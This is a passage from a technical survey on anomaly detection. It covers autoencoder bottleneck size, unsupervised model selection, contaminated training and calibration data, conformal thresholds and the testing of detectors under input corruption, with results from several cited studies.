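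Yong and Brintrup's results conflict less with those of Cai and colleagues than they seem to. The smallest bottleneck that Yong and Brintrup tried had a tenth as many numbers as the input, or about 307 for a CIFAR photograph. Cai and colleagues worked with images of 4,096 pixels, never used a bottleneck of more than 128 numbers, and got their best results with between 4 and 32. Because Yong and Brintrup compared only wide bottlenecks, their results cannot show whether a very narrow one would be better. The two studies also looked for different kinds of anomaly, since a picture of a house number differs from normal images throughout, while a lesion changes only part of an image that otherwise looks healthy.

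The type of number in the bottleneck matters too. Diop and Plantevit (2026), in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, describe an autoencoder for tables of numbers in which every bottleneck unit stands for a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Let mₖ(x) be close to 1 if the input x lies well inside box k and close to 0 if it lies far outside. With K boxes, unit k passes on

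fₖ(x) = mₖ(x) / (m₁(x) + … + m_K(x)),

so the K numbers always add up to 1. The decoder tries to rebuild the input from these shares.

Diop and Plantevit varied the number of units, K, from 5 to 300 on three datasets. The AUROC levelled off well before K reached 200, and adding more units did not lower it. As K grew, the model reconstructed normal inputs more accurately, while the average error on anomalies stayed high. Each additional principal component adds another direction with no reconstruction error, but a box can only indicate that an input is outside it. Diop and Plantevit prove that the shares approach fixed values when an input lies far enough beyond all the boxes in every feature the boxes constrain. The decoder then returns nearly the same output wherever the input lies, so the error grows as the input moves farther from the boxes.

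The proof covers an extreme case, since a typical anomaly is unusual in only a few features. For typical anomalies, the paper shows only that the units the input violates lose weight, and it gives no lower limit for the error. Even in the extreme case, the guaranteed limit requires a decoder that cannot amplify small changes much, and using this decoder reduced the average AUROC on six datasets from 90.8% to 85.1%. Still, the design shows that K=200 and d=200 can represent very different amounts of compression, because compression depends on what each unit can transmit as well as on the number of units.

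Detectors with similar rankings can also raise very different alarms, as happened with Stocco and Calzana's recurrent network. Zeleny and Gawron (2026), *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals*, used an autoencoder to detect chatter, a harmful vibration of the cutting tool. They compared bottlenecks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers on public recordings from a lathe. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the detection rate. They also computed the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, at thresholds set with labelled data. Both columns use the mean absolute error over the whole image as the anomaly score.

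| Bottleneck dimension | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The ranking hardly changed, but the F1 score at the threshold fell to 0.53 for a bottleneck of 16, the size Zeleny and Gawron had selected for their main application, a different cutting process. The low score may be partly due to chance, since its standard deviation was 0.31, but it is still a reason to repeat the comparison of bottlenecks at working thresholds.

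None of these four autoencoder studies added noise or other corruption to the test inputs when varying the bottleneck, so the sizes they found best are best for clean data. In the six-value example, a builder who cared only about unusual fifth values and tested on clean data would choose three components, which would give the highest false alarm rate once the sensor became noisy.

### Choosing without labelled anomalies

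With enough labelled anomalies, a builder could try every bottleneck size and keep the one that detects the most anomalies. Most builders have few or none, and they can't use the training error to choose instead, because it would always favour the largest bottleneck. A larger bottleneck can do everything a smaller one can, so the lowest achievable training error never rises with d. Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024), in *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, also warn that a model with low training error can still detect anomalies poorly.

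Explained variance is easy to compute, but using it to choose the number of components requires an arbitrary limit. In the six-value example, two components explain 92.1% of the variance and three explain 99.2%. With a limit of 90%, the detector keeps two components and misses the unusual fifth value, while with 95% it keeps three and misses the unusual third value. Both limits are common, and the normal data give no reason to prefer either.

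A builder can also run several detectors of different sizes, instead of choosing one size, and raise the alarm if any of them fires. This detects a wider range of anomalies, but the combined alarm is about as vulnerable to noise as its most sensitive detector. Suppose the detectors with two and three components each have a false alarm rate of 0.5% on clean data. Together they always detect both anomalies in the example and flag at most 1% of clean normal inputs. Under noise of variance 0.04, they flag about 10%, nearly all because of the detector with three components. Adding the two raw scores would work less well, because the ordinary variation of the third value would dominate the sum and hide the unusual fifth value again.

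Another option is to learn from earlier datasets with labelled anomalies. Ding and colleagues do this with HYPER, a system that chooses an autoencoder's depth and layer widths, along with settings such as the dropout rate, the fraction of units switched off at random during training. HYPER uses a model to predict how well a detector will perform from its settings, its scores and a summary of the dataset. This model is trained on the earlier datasets, where the true performance is known. HYPER also uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to produce approximate weights for many candidate autoencoders without training each one from scratch. On a new dataset without labels, HYPER tries settings near its current best guess, moves to those with the best predicted performance, and repeats this until the prediction stops improving.

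Ding and colleagues tested HYPER on 35 tabular datasets. Each time, HYPER learned from 28 of them and chose settings for the other seven. They gave the settings a rank from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) based on AUROC.

| Way of choosing the settings | Average rank |
|---|---|
| HYPER | 0.30 |
| ELECT, an earlier learned selector | 0.36 |
| Settings that did best on past datasets | 0.47 |
| Random choice | 0.56 |
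| Agreement between candidate models | 0.56 |
| Defaults of a popular software library | 0.60 |

The defaults did slightly worse than a random choice. Preferring models that agree with one another did not help either, perhaps because many models can miss the same anomalies. HYPER took 22 hours to learn from the past datasets and then about 14 minutes for each new one. Because HYPER changes several settings at once, these results do not show how much of the gain came from the degree of compression.

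HYPER's advantage depends on how closely the past datasets resemble the new one. After learning from tasks with the handwritten digits 0 to 5, it beat the default settings on seven of eight tasks with the digits 6 to 9. When Ding and colleagues applied the same selector to pictures of clothing, it did worse than a random choice on three of five tasks, and the average AUROC was almost the same, 84.5% against 84.2%. HYPER may therefore help a factory that has labelled faults from several similar products, but there is little reason to expect an improvement for a new kind of sensor.

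The predictor also learns to favour high AUROC on the data it has seen, and Ding and colleagues did not test the chosen detectors under added noise. They note that another performance measure could replace AUROC. A builder could, for example, train the predictor on detection rates at thresholds that keep false alarms on noisy normal data below an agreed limit.

A builder can measure how much noise each number of components, d, tolerates without any examples of anomalies. For each candidate d, the builder sets the threshold on clean normal inputs held out from training, adds the expected sensor noise to further normal inputs, and counts the alarms. In the six-value example, a 5% limit on false alarms under noise of variance 0.04 would rule out three, four and five components and leave one or two. To choose between those, the builder must specify which deviations matter, for instance by inserting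 artificial ones of a stated size, as in the table for the six values. Two components would be the better choice if an unusual third value is the main concern. If the alarm must also catch a fifth value of 1, no number of components can do so within the limit, and the builder needs a quieter sensor, a correction for its noise or a different score.

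## Preparing the training data and setting the threshold

It is hard to ensure that the normal data used to set a threshold are clean, because builders can rarely check every record. A week of ordinary network traffic may contain an unnoticed attack, and an inspector sorting thousands of photographs will overlook some scratches. Anomalies left in the training data can distort both the model and the threshold.

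### How contamination hides anomalies

In the six-value example, the model with three components always detected an unusual fifth value. Now suppose the fifth value is 5 in 5% of the training records, while the other values vary as usual. These records raise the variance of the fifth value from 0.04 to about 1.23, above the third value's variance of 1. Principal component analysis therefore keeps the fifth value instead of the third, and the model reproduces every fifth value exactly, however unusual. Ordinary variation in the third value now enters the score, so the threshold that passes 99% of normal inputs rises from 0.45 to about 6.7.

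With less than 4% contamination, the model would have kept the same components as before. A neural network has no such exact cutoff, but a frequent anomaly can affect it similarly, because learning to copy that anomaly can lower the average training error more than learning a rare detail of normal data.

Anomalies in the calibration data, the records whose scores set the threshold, can push the threshold too high even if the model is sound. Suppose 5% of these records are anomalies that outscore everything else. A threshold that flags the top 1% of the records then lies among the anomalies' own scores and misses 80% of such anomalies. More generally, if a share ε of the calibration data are anomalies of this kind and the builder flags a smaller share α, the alarm misses 1 − α/ε of them. It also gives practically no false alarms, so the operators have no reason to suspect a problem.

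### Experiments with contaminated training data

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers. In one test, they copied the anomalies up to six times in both the training and test sets to imitate recording errors that repeat an entry. With six copies, the median change in AUROC was −16.4% for unsupervised detectors, −0.05% for semi-supervised ones and +0.13% for supervised ones. Copying every test anomaly equally often does not change the AUROC, so the unsupervised detectors' drop must come from training. If 5% of the records are initially anomalies, six copies of each raise the share to 24%. The copies are also identical, so a detector that looks for isolated records no longer finds them isolated.

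This result supports Chalapathy and Chawla's claim that unsupervised detectors are especially sensitive, at least to this kind of contamination. But "semi-supervised" in ADBench mostly means that the detector receives labels for some of the anomalies, and in this test it received all of them. The result therefore shows that labels protect a detector, not that a detector is safe if it learns only from data assumed to be normal. The labels need not be perfect, since flipping 5% of them lowered the median AUROC by only 1.5% for semi-supervised detectors and 1.9% for supervised ones.

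Detectors trained only on supposedly normal data can perform much worse when that data contains anomalies. In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained six deep detectors on normal network traffic mixed with 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% attacks. The table gives F1 scores for four of them. DAGMM estimates a density from an autoencoder's output, DSEBM learns a score called an energy, and DUAD repeatedly clusters the training data and drops the most variable clusters.

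| Detector | KDDCUP, clean | KDDCUP, 12% | NSL-KDD, clean | NSL-KDD, 12% | IDS2018, clean | IDS2018, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 94% | 70% | 94% | 81% | 63% | 42% |
| DAGMM | 94% | 41% | 86% | 78% | 42% | 16% |
| DSEBM | 97% | 93% | 93% | 79% | 33% | 32% |
| DUAD | 97% | 88% | 92% | 92% | 68% | 44% |

DUAD's cleaning worked well on NSL-KDD but not on IDS2018, the most recent dataset, where some attacks closely resemble normal traffic. The overall scores also don't show how well each type of attack is detected. When Nkashama and colleagues added only 1% of botnet attacks to the IDS2018 training data, the autoencoder's F1 score fell from 63% to 53%, and it no longer detected any botnet attacks. An attacker who can add a few records to the training data could exploit this.

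These figures probably understate the harm in practice, because Nkashama and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the F1 score on a labelled fifth of the test set. They therefore exclude the error from setting a threshold on contaminated scores. A later study, *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024), also found that contamination made six detectors significantly worse. It proposes an autoencoder that pulls compressed normal data towards a learned centre, and reports better resistance to contamination.

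A small share of anomalies in the training data can cause most of the loss in detection performance. On seven small tabular datasets, the average AUROC of Diop and Plantevit's autoencoder with boxes in the bottleneck fell from 83.3% on clean training data to 75.1% with 5% anomalies. It then declined more slowly, to 73.5% with 10% and 72.0% with 20%.

*BAAF* (McIntosh and Albu, 2026) reports an even steeper fall for images. Eight detectors averaged an AUROC of 96.2% on MVTec AD after clean training and 76.2% when 10% of the training images showed defects. PatchCore, which stores normal patches, fell from 99.5% to 77.2%. However, the defective training images were also in the test set, and a detector that has stored an image will give it a low anomaly score. According to McIntosh and Albu, earlier studies found that ordinary detectors perform almost as well as contamination-tolerant ones when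 the two sets share no defective images. They defend the harder test by arguing that faults like those in the training data will eventually recur in a long deployment. That argument is reasonable for a worn tool that keeps leaving the same scratch, but the test exaggerates the harm from faults that never recur.

### Removing anomalies without labels

If nobody can label the training data, the builder has to assume something about how anomalies differ from normal records. Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, assume that normal data are easy to compress and that corruption affects only a small part of the data. They split the data matrix X into

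X = L + S,

where an autoencoder can reproduce L well, and S holds the anomalies and noise. A common way to find such a split is to minimise

‖X − S − X̂‖² + λ‖S‖₁,

where X̂ is the autoencoder's output, ‖S‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries in S, and λ sets how much it costs to put something there. Training alternates between two steps. With S fixed, the autoencoder trains on X − S. With the autoencoder fixed, every entry whose error exceeds λ/2 moves into S, except for a remainder of λ/2. If λ is 0.2, an error of 0.9 puts 0.8 into S and leaves 0.1 for the autoencoder to correct, while an error of 0.05 stays where it is. A grossly wrong value therefore has limited influence on training.

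The method fails when the corruption isn't sparse or when the autoencoder can reproduce it. Mild noise in every value stays below λ/2 and remains in the training data. An anomaly that recurs in the same form, like the fifth value of 5, takes only one extra component to reproduce, so it can end up in L. Zhou and Paffenroth also describe a version that penalises whole rows or columns of S, which suits data where entire records are damaged or one sensor is faulty.

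SoftPatch, an extension of PatchCore, makes a similar assumption about image patches. It compares the density of training patches around each patch with the density around its neighbours, then discards a fixed share of the most isolated patches and stores the rest. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* that this stops working when defects are common enough to form dense groups of their own. Discarding isolated patches may also remove rare but harmless details, which would later cause false alarms.

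Their own method, MeDS, draws 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the stored patches. It scores every training patch by its average distance to the nearest patch in each sample. If a patch has k close matches in the training data, counting itself, the probability that a sample contains none of them is about 0.9ᵏ. This is 90% for a unique scratch, so most samples contain nothing close to it, but only 0.5% for a normal patch with 50 matches. A network is then trained to reproduce these scores, and continues training only on images that score below a limit. The limit starts at the median score and rises slightly during training.

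The next table shows image-level AUROC on MVTec AD. Dinomaly detects anomalies by reconstructing features, and FUN-AD is another method designed for contaminated data. As before, the contaminating images were also in the test set.

| Detector | Clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 99.6% | 95.2% | 92.2% | 87.4% |
| Dinomaly with MeDS | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| SoftPatch | 98.8% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
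| FUN-AD | 81.9% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

FUN-AD has the opposite weakness. It is designed for training data that contain anomalies, so it discards useful normal images when the data are clean. MeDS works only if most training images are normal, and its sampling step can't distinguish a defect with 50 close matches from a normal detail with 50. On clean data, it also lowered Dinomaly's AUROC on VisA from 98.5% to 97.5%.

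McIntosh and Albu use voting instead, which works with any detector that learns from normal data. They split the training set at random into, say, four parts and train a detector on each. The three detectors that did not train on an image then vote on it, and the method removes the image if most of them flag it. A final detector trains on the remaining images. With 10% contamination, voting raised the average AUROC of the eight detectors tested from 76.2% to 93.3%, but with clean data it lowered the average from 96.2% to 94.5%. Training takes about five times as long, but the final detector runs at about the same speed.

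Voting relies on anomalies being rare and different from one another. McIntosh and Albu tested this by contaminating the training set at an average level of 12%, mainly with the most common category of defect. PatchCore with voting still reached 97.8%, about the same as with mixed defects at similar levels, because defects in the same category, such as two scratches, can still look different. Near-identical faults are harder to remove. If the same fault occurs in six images of a large training set, there is about a 91% chance that at least two of the three voting detectors were trained on it and so wrongly keep a given image. This assumes that a detector accepts any fault that occurs in its own part of the training data.

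All these methods have trouble with an anomaly that recurs often in the same form, because without labels it looks like another kind of normal data. A builder who suspects such an anomaly needs a person to inspect some of the records, and the scores can help decide which ones. Sorting the training images by their MeDS score greatly reduced the number an inspector would have to view to find every contaminated one.

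### From scores to a threshold

The simplest threshold is a quantile. The builder scores n normal records that the model did not train on and picks a value that only a fraction α of the scores exceed.

A conformal p-value turns this into an exact statement about false alarms. If s₁, …, sₙ are the calibration scores and s is the score of a new input, then

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The alarm goes off when p ≤ α. With 999 calibration records and α = 1%, this happens when at most nine of them score as high as the new input. If the new input is normal, then

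P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

The guarantee holds because a new normal score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. It holds even for a poor anomaly score and, unlike Stocco and Calzana's gamma curve, requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that without such calibration, builders typically learn a threshold's false alarm rate only after deployment.

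The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration records. Even then, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the guarantee is only marginal, meaning it averages over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 99 records and a 1% limit, about one calibration set in seven gives a threshold whose actual false alarm rate exceeds 2%. With 999 records, only about one in 200 does. The paper also provides a more cautious method for builders who want a guarantee for the calibration set they have.

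### Anomalies in the calibration data

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out what happens to the guarantee when the calibration set contains n₀ normal records and n₁ anomalies. The false alarm rate is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the calibration anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. In the earlier example, with 950 normal records, 50 high-scoring anomalies and α = 1%, F is about 0.8 and the limit is close to zero. If all the anomalies instead score below the threshold, F is 1 and the limit is α(1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), or 1.05%. Contamination at this level can therefore hardly increase false alarms, but it can greatly reduce detection. On nine real datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that contamination did make the alarm too cautious.

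*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) derives a similar result and concludes that the conformal method "fails safe". This is fair in physics, where the main worry is a false discovery, but the dangerous error for a runtime monitor is usually a missed anomaly, which makes the same failure unsafe.

An obvious way to handle contaminated calibration data is to remove the highest scores. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the top 2%, on the assumption that anomalies rarely exceed that share in city traffic. If the data were in fact clean, a threshold that flags 1% of the remaining scores would give a false alarm rate of about 3%. The paper's guarantee loosens from α to α plus the trimmed share plus the contaminated share. If α is 1% and both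 shares are 2%, the guarantee loosens to 5%.

Bashari and colleagues instead ask a person to label the highest-scoring calibration records, for instance the top 50, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. In the example with 1,000 records, this would find all 50 anomalies and restore the intended threshold. With a less accurate score, some anomalies would remain and the threshold would stay somewhat too high. In their experiments, labelling improved detection most when the permitted false alarm rate was low and the calibration set contained few anomalies. Safety monitors often face these conditions, so a short labelling session is probably the best first step for a builder who doubts the calibration data.

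### Separate thresholds for separate conditions

The conformal guarantee requires a new normal input to be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Corruption at run time, or any other change in how inputs are recorded, breaks this condition even if the calibration set is perfectly clean. In the linear example with 784 pixels, a conformal threshold would be practically the same as the earlier one, so noise of 0.05 would again set off the alarm on 98% of normal images. Successive video frames cause a similar problem, because thousands of frames from one drive may provide little information about the next drive.

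If the alarm should tolerate the noise, the builder can add noisy normal images to the calibration set. But a single threshold for all images misses more anomalies in clean images and raises more false alarms on noisy ones than separate thresholds would. Suppose 90% of the images in the linear example are clean, 10% have noise of 0.05, and an anomaly adds 1.5 to an image's expected score. The table compares a single threshold (10.03) with separate thresholds for clean images (8.45) and noisy images (10.56), both with an overall false alarm rate of 1%.

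| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, clean images | 0% | 1% |
| False alarms, noisy images | 10% | 1% |
| Anomalies detected, clean images | 2% | 89% |
| Anomalies detected, noisy images | 94% | 72% |

When all images share one threshold, the noisy 10% cause all the false alarms and make the detector miss almost every anomaly in the other 90%. Setting a separate threshold for each group corrects both problems, although noise still hides some anomalies.

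Statisticians call such separate calibration *Mondrian*. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) applies it to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, calibrating separately for each class that its classifier predicts. At a 2.5% limit, the alarm caught 91.9% of the rare objects that the classifier had assigned to one class and all the rare objects in the other classes. Using the predicted class requires no extra sensor, but corruption can make the classifier predict the wrong class. For a camera, the gain setting or a light sensor is a more independent way to choose the threshold.

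Each condition needs its own calibration set, with at least 99 normal records for a 1% limit and preferably many more. The system must also recognise the condition correctly, since applying the clean threshold to a noisy image brings back the 98% false alarm rate. Bashari and colleagues mention another approach that gives calibration records more weight if they resemble the new conditions. This weighting can't help if the calibration set contains nothing like those conditions, and neither approach guarantees a false alarm rate for a kind of fog or sensor fault that nobody has recorded.

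## Testing the detector on corrupted inputs

A threshold calibrated on clean data has no guarantees once the recording conditions change, so builders have to measure how the alarm behaves on corrupted inputs. Many published tests measure only how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal inputs, without applying the fixed threshold that a deployed system would use.

### Four groups of inputs and one threshold

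The test needs normal and anomalous inputs, each in a clean and a corrupted version. The tester sets the threshold on separate clean normal data and keeps it fixed for all four groups.

| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | False alarm rate in the planned conditions | False alarm rate under corruption |
| Anomalous inputs | Detection rate in the planned conditions | Detection rate under corruption |

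Leaving out a group of test inputs can make a useless detector look good. A detector that flags every noisy image catches all the noisy anomalies, and its false alarms appear only when the test includes corrupted normal inputs. A detector that never flags anything makes no errors if it is tested only on normal inputs.

The specification determines which alarms on corrupted normal inputs count as false. Under an error specification, the tester also has to run the guarded model on these inputs to find out which ones it gets wrong.

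The test should include a corruption that adds detail, such as noise, and one that removes it, such as haze, because the two can move a score in opposite directions. It should also combine them, since their effects can cancel out. Each corruption needs several severities, from barely visible to severe enough that the guarded model fails, to show where the false alarm rate begins to climb. The test should include some types of corruption that were not used to train or tune the detector.

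Testers should add corruption where it would enter the real system. For example, the drone detector of Mantegazza and colleagues shrank frames from 512 to 64 pixels a side. If shrinking averages blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, it divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 8, so camera noise of 0.05 is only about 0.006 when it reaches the detector. Adding noise of 0.05 to the shrunken frame would then simulate a camera with eight times as much noise.

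Measuring a low false alarm rate accurately requires many test inputs. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 1,000 normal images will usually give an estimate between 0.4% and 1.6%, and one with 8,000 images will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. Ten corrupted copies of one photograph provide less information than ten different photographs, because the copies' scores tend to rise and fall together.

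The same design would suit text, where the corrupted version could be a paraphrase of a request or the same request with typing errors, but the experiments below all use images or tables.

### How the AUROC hides false alarms

Suppose a detector's scores follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for clean normal inputs and on 3 for clean anomalies. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose noise adds 2 to every score and haze subtracts 2.

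| Condition | AUROC within the condition | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3% | 1% | 75% |
| Noise | 98.3% | 37% | 99.6% |
| Haze | 98.3% | 0% | 9% |

Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold is fixed, so more than a third of normal inputs exceed it in noise, and most anomalies fall below it in haze. Reporting only the AUROC for each condition would make this detector look perfectly robust.

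Real noise can raise every score by nearly the same amount. In the linear example with 784 pixels, suppose an anomaly adds 1.5 to an image's expected score. Noise of 0.05 then lowers the AUROC only from 99.4% to 97.9% but raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 98%.

Testing on clean and corrupted inputs together reveals part of the problem. The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 does this with altered and unaltered images of familiar classes. If half of the normal inputs in the Gaussian example were noisy and all the anomalies were clean, the AUROC would fall to 87%. That drop is a warning, but it doesn't show that noisy inputs set off the alarm 37% of the time. The AUROC also depends on the share of noisy inputs in the test, which may be quite different from the share in operation.

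### A hardware monitor with a fixed false alarm rate

Sateesan and Dushku (2026) kept the alarm settings fixed while they corrupted the images to test TERMon, a small circuit that monitors an image classifier. The circuit receives eight numbers for each image. Two are the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, and three summarise activations inside the classifier. The other three describe the classifier's output: the largest class probability, its lead over the second largest, and the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

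Sateesan and Dushku used 50,000 clean training images to find the normal range of each of TERMon's eight numbers for each class. TERMon flags an image if any of its numbers falls outside the range for the predicted class. They aimed for a total false alarm rate of at most 1%, so each range excludes 1%/16, or 0.0625%, of the clean values at each end. On 8,000 clean test images, the measured false alarm rate was 1.03%.

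They then tested TERMon on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities. The table shows the results for the highest severity.

| Corruption | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| Lost contrast | 76.2% |
| Fog | 15.3% |
| Brightness | 5.7% |
| Impulse noise | 5.1% |
| Snow | 4.1% |
| Each of the ten others, including blur | under 2.3% |

Most of these figures look good under a novelty specification, because even severe blur adds hardly any false alarms. But TERMon also flagged only 13.6% of house numbers, which are a new kind of subject for this classifier. Since it rarely flags anything, its tolerance of blur is weak evidence that it works well. Under a distribution specification, it misses most of the corrupted images. Judging it under an error specification would require the classifier's accuracy on each type of corrupted image, which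 Sateesan and Dushku do not report.

The tests of TERMon do report accuracy for another kind of damage, random bit flips in the classifier's stored weights. Of 18 damaged classifiers with 32-bit weights, eight stayed within 0.1 percentage points of their original accuracy, and TERMon flagged 1.0–1.1% of their images, about as many as for the undamaged classifier. The other ten lost 49.6–73.7 points, and TERMon flagged 66.5–100% of their images. The 18 classifiers come from only three random sequences of flips, so they are not 18 independent trials. Still, tests with corrupted inputs should also report the flag rate next to the loss of accuracy, to show whether the detector flags more images when the classifier becomes less accurate.

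The experiments also show that the AUROC can be misleading even without corruption. Output entropy alone had an AUROC of 83.6% for telling house numbers from clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers. House numbers usually have higher entropy than a typical photograph, but some photographs are hard for the classifier and have very high entropy. Keeping false alarms to 1% therefore requires a threshold that few house numbers exceed.

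TERMon reacts to lost contrast mainly through one of its eight numbers, the standard deviation of the pixels. A check on this number alone, at 1% false alarms, flagged 82.4% of the low-contrast images, whereas a Mahalanobis distance over all eight flagged only 27.6%. A simplified calculation shows why combining the numbers can reduce detection. Suppose the eight numbers are independent and Gaussian on clean data, and a corruption moves one of them by 3.5 standard deviations. With 1% false alarms in each case, a check on that number alone detects 82% of the corrupted inputs, eight separate range checks detect about 61%, and a threshold on the sum of the eight squared deviations detects about 46%. If the builder knows how a sensor usually fails, a separate check for that failure can be worthwhile.

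All of these results come from one small classifier, which was 84.0% accurate on clean images. A larger network might produce activations that separate noisy or novel images better. Adding more activations from the same network, for up to 232 values instead of eight, only increased the share of house numbers that the Mahalanobis distance detected from 4.9% to 5.4%.

### Noise on a food-sorting line

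*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detectors that add an anomaly score to an already trained classifier. Its images show more than three million objects, photographed in free fall against a blue background on a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. The noise test used a classifier trained to distinguish seven kinds of almond. The anomalies were other foods, non-food objects such as glass and cigarette butts, photographs from public collections, and artificial images.

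Krumpl and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.1, or about 3 to 26 grey levels out of 255. More noise generally made the detectors worse, but at 0.05 and 0.1 the nearest-neighbour score became better at detecting every group of anomalies except other foods. They suggest that the noise may add cues that distinguish distant anomalies.

Noise may still harm a nearest-neighbour alarm despite this improvement. The main measure is the share of anomalies missed when the threshold lets through 95% or 99% of the normal test images, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5% or 1% regardless of noise. If noise added 1 to normal scores and 2 to anomalous ones in the Gaussian example, the AUROC would rise from 98.3% to 99.8%, but false alarms at the threshold set on clean data would also rise, from 1% to 9%.

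The term "false positive rate" also means different things in different papers. Krumpl and colleagues use it for the share of anomalies that are missed, because much of this literature treats normal inputs as the positive class. Sateesan and Dushku use it for false alarms.

The artificial images work like software unit tests, which check one simple case at a time. They include random noise, plain colours, stripes and normal images with shuffled pixels, and can imitate a failed camera or a transmission error. Many follow the settings that Bitterwolf and colleagues used for NINCO, a collection of test images for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over four food-sorting tasks, two network designs and three training runs. The Gram score compares products of activations in several network layers with those for normal images. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the classifier's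 output.

| Score | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 99.9% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.0% | 20% | 35% |
| OpenMax | 93.2% | 27% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7% | 24% | 33% |
| Largest class probability | 77.7% | 62% | 80% |

OpenMax has a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance, but at 1% false alarms it misses about twice as many of the artificial images. Choosing between them by AUROC would therefore lead to the worse detector for a machine that must discard no more than 1% of good food.

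A frame of pure noise has no subject that a classifier could recognise, so an alarm is right under any of the three specifications. A detector that misses such frames is clearly unsuitable as a guard against camera failure, but detecting them doesn't show how it responds to a slightly noisy image of an almond. For some of the artificial images, the right response depends on the specification. One type is a normal image with its colour channels swapped, which still shows an almond and so wouldn't call for an alarm under a novelty specification.

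A detector with a good average can also miss most anomalies of a particular kind. The Gram score, the best of the 22 overall, missed an average of 20% of non-food objects at a 5% false-alarm rate. But in the almond task, it missed 57.6% of cigarette butts and 90.6% of wood pellets. A test report should therefore give separate results for each important kind of anomaly and each corruption.

The anomaly score that performs best on one benchmark may not perform best on another. Scores computed from internal features did well on the sorting-machine benchmark, while methods that clip or rescale activations perform best on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this difference to the machine's uniform background and controlled lighting, which make the features of the normal classes more compact.

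Their check for class information in the background is worth copying. They covered each almond with plain blue and trained a classifier on the rest of the image. It reached only 18.8% accuracy on seven classes, so the lighting and background carried almost no information about the class. Without such a check, a detector may seem to recognise anomalies when it is only responding to differences in lighting or background between photographs taken on different days.

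### Changes of light, viewpoint and background

In factory inspection, changes of lighting or viewpoint may be part of normal operation. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces M²AD, a benchmark of 119,880 images showing 999 intact and damaged objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings. In the test on single images, the detectors trained on normal images from all 120 combinations of angle and lighting, so the test introduced no new conditions. The best of the five detectors, Dinomaly, had an AUROC of 81.3%, compared with 99.6% on MVTec AD, where each product appears in nearly constant conditions. The other four scored between 60.5% and 78.8%.

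Adding the expected variation to the training data was not enough to make these detectors reliable. But lighting and viewpoint may not explain the whole 18-percentage-point gap, because the objects and defects also differ. Some defects cover only four pixels in a 256 by 256 image. In a second test, which combined the scores from all ten lighting settings for each view, doubling the image resolution raised Dinomaly's AUROC from 83.0% to 88.3%, so small defects probably account for part of the gap.

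M²AD contains the images needed to separate these causes. A tester could train a detector on images from one lighting setting, fix its threshold, and apply it to the same objects under all ten settings. The objects and defects would stay the same, so any change in false alarms or detections would come from the lighting.

The single-image test also leaves out the hardest cases. Shadows or glare can hide a defect completely, so Cao and colleagues trained networks to find the defects and removed the damaged images in which these networks failed, leaving about 75% of them. This makes the comparison of detectors fairer, but a factory would also have to count the defects that its lighting hides. A detector that caught 80% of the visible defects and none of the hidden ones would catch only 60% of all defects.

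AeBAD-S uses photographs of aero-engine blades to test detectors under conditions absent from training. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUROC of several detectors for each condition. Reverse Distillation, MMR and MiniMaxAD are detectors for industrial inspection, like PatchCore.

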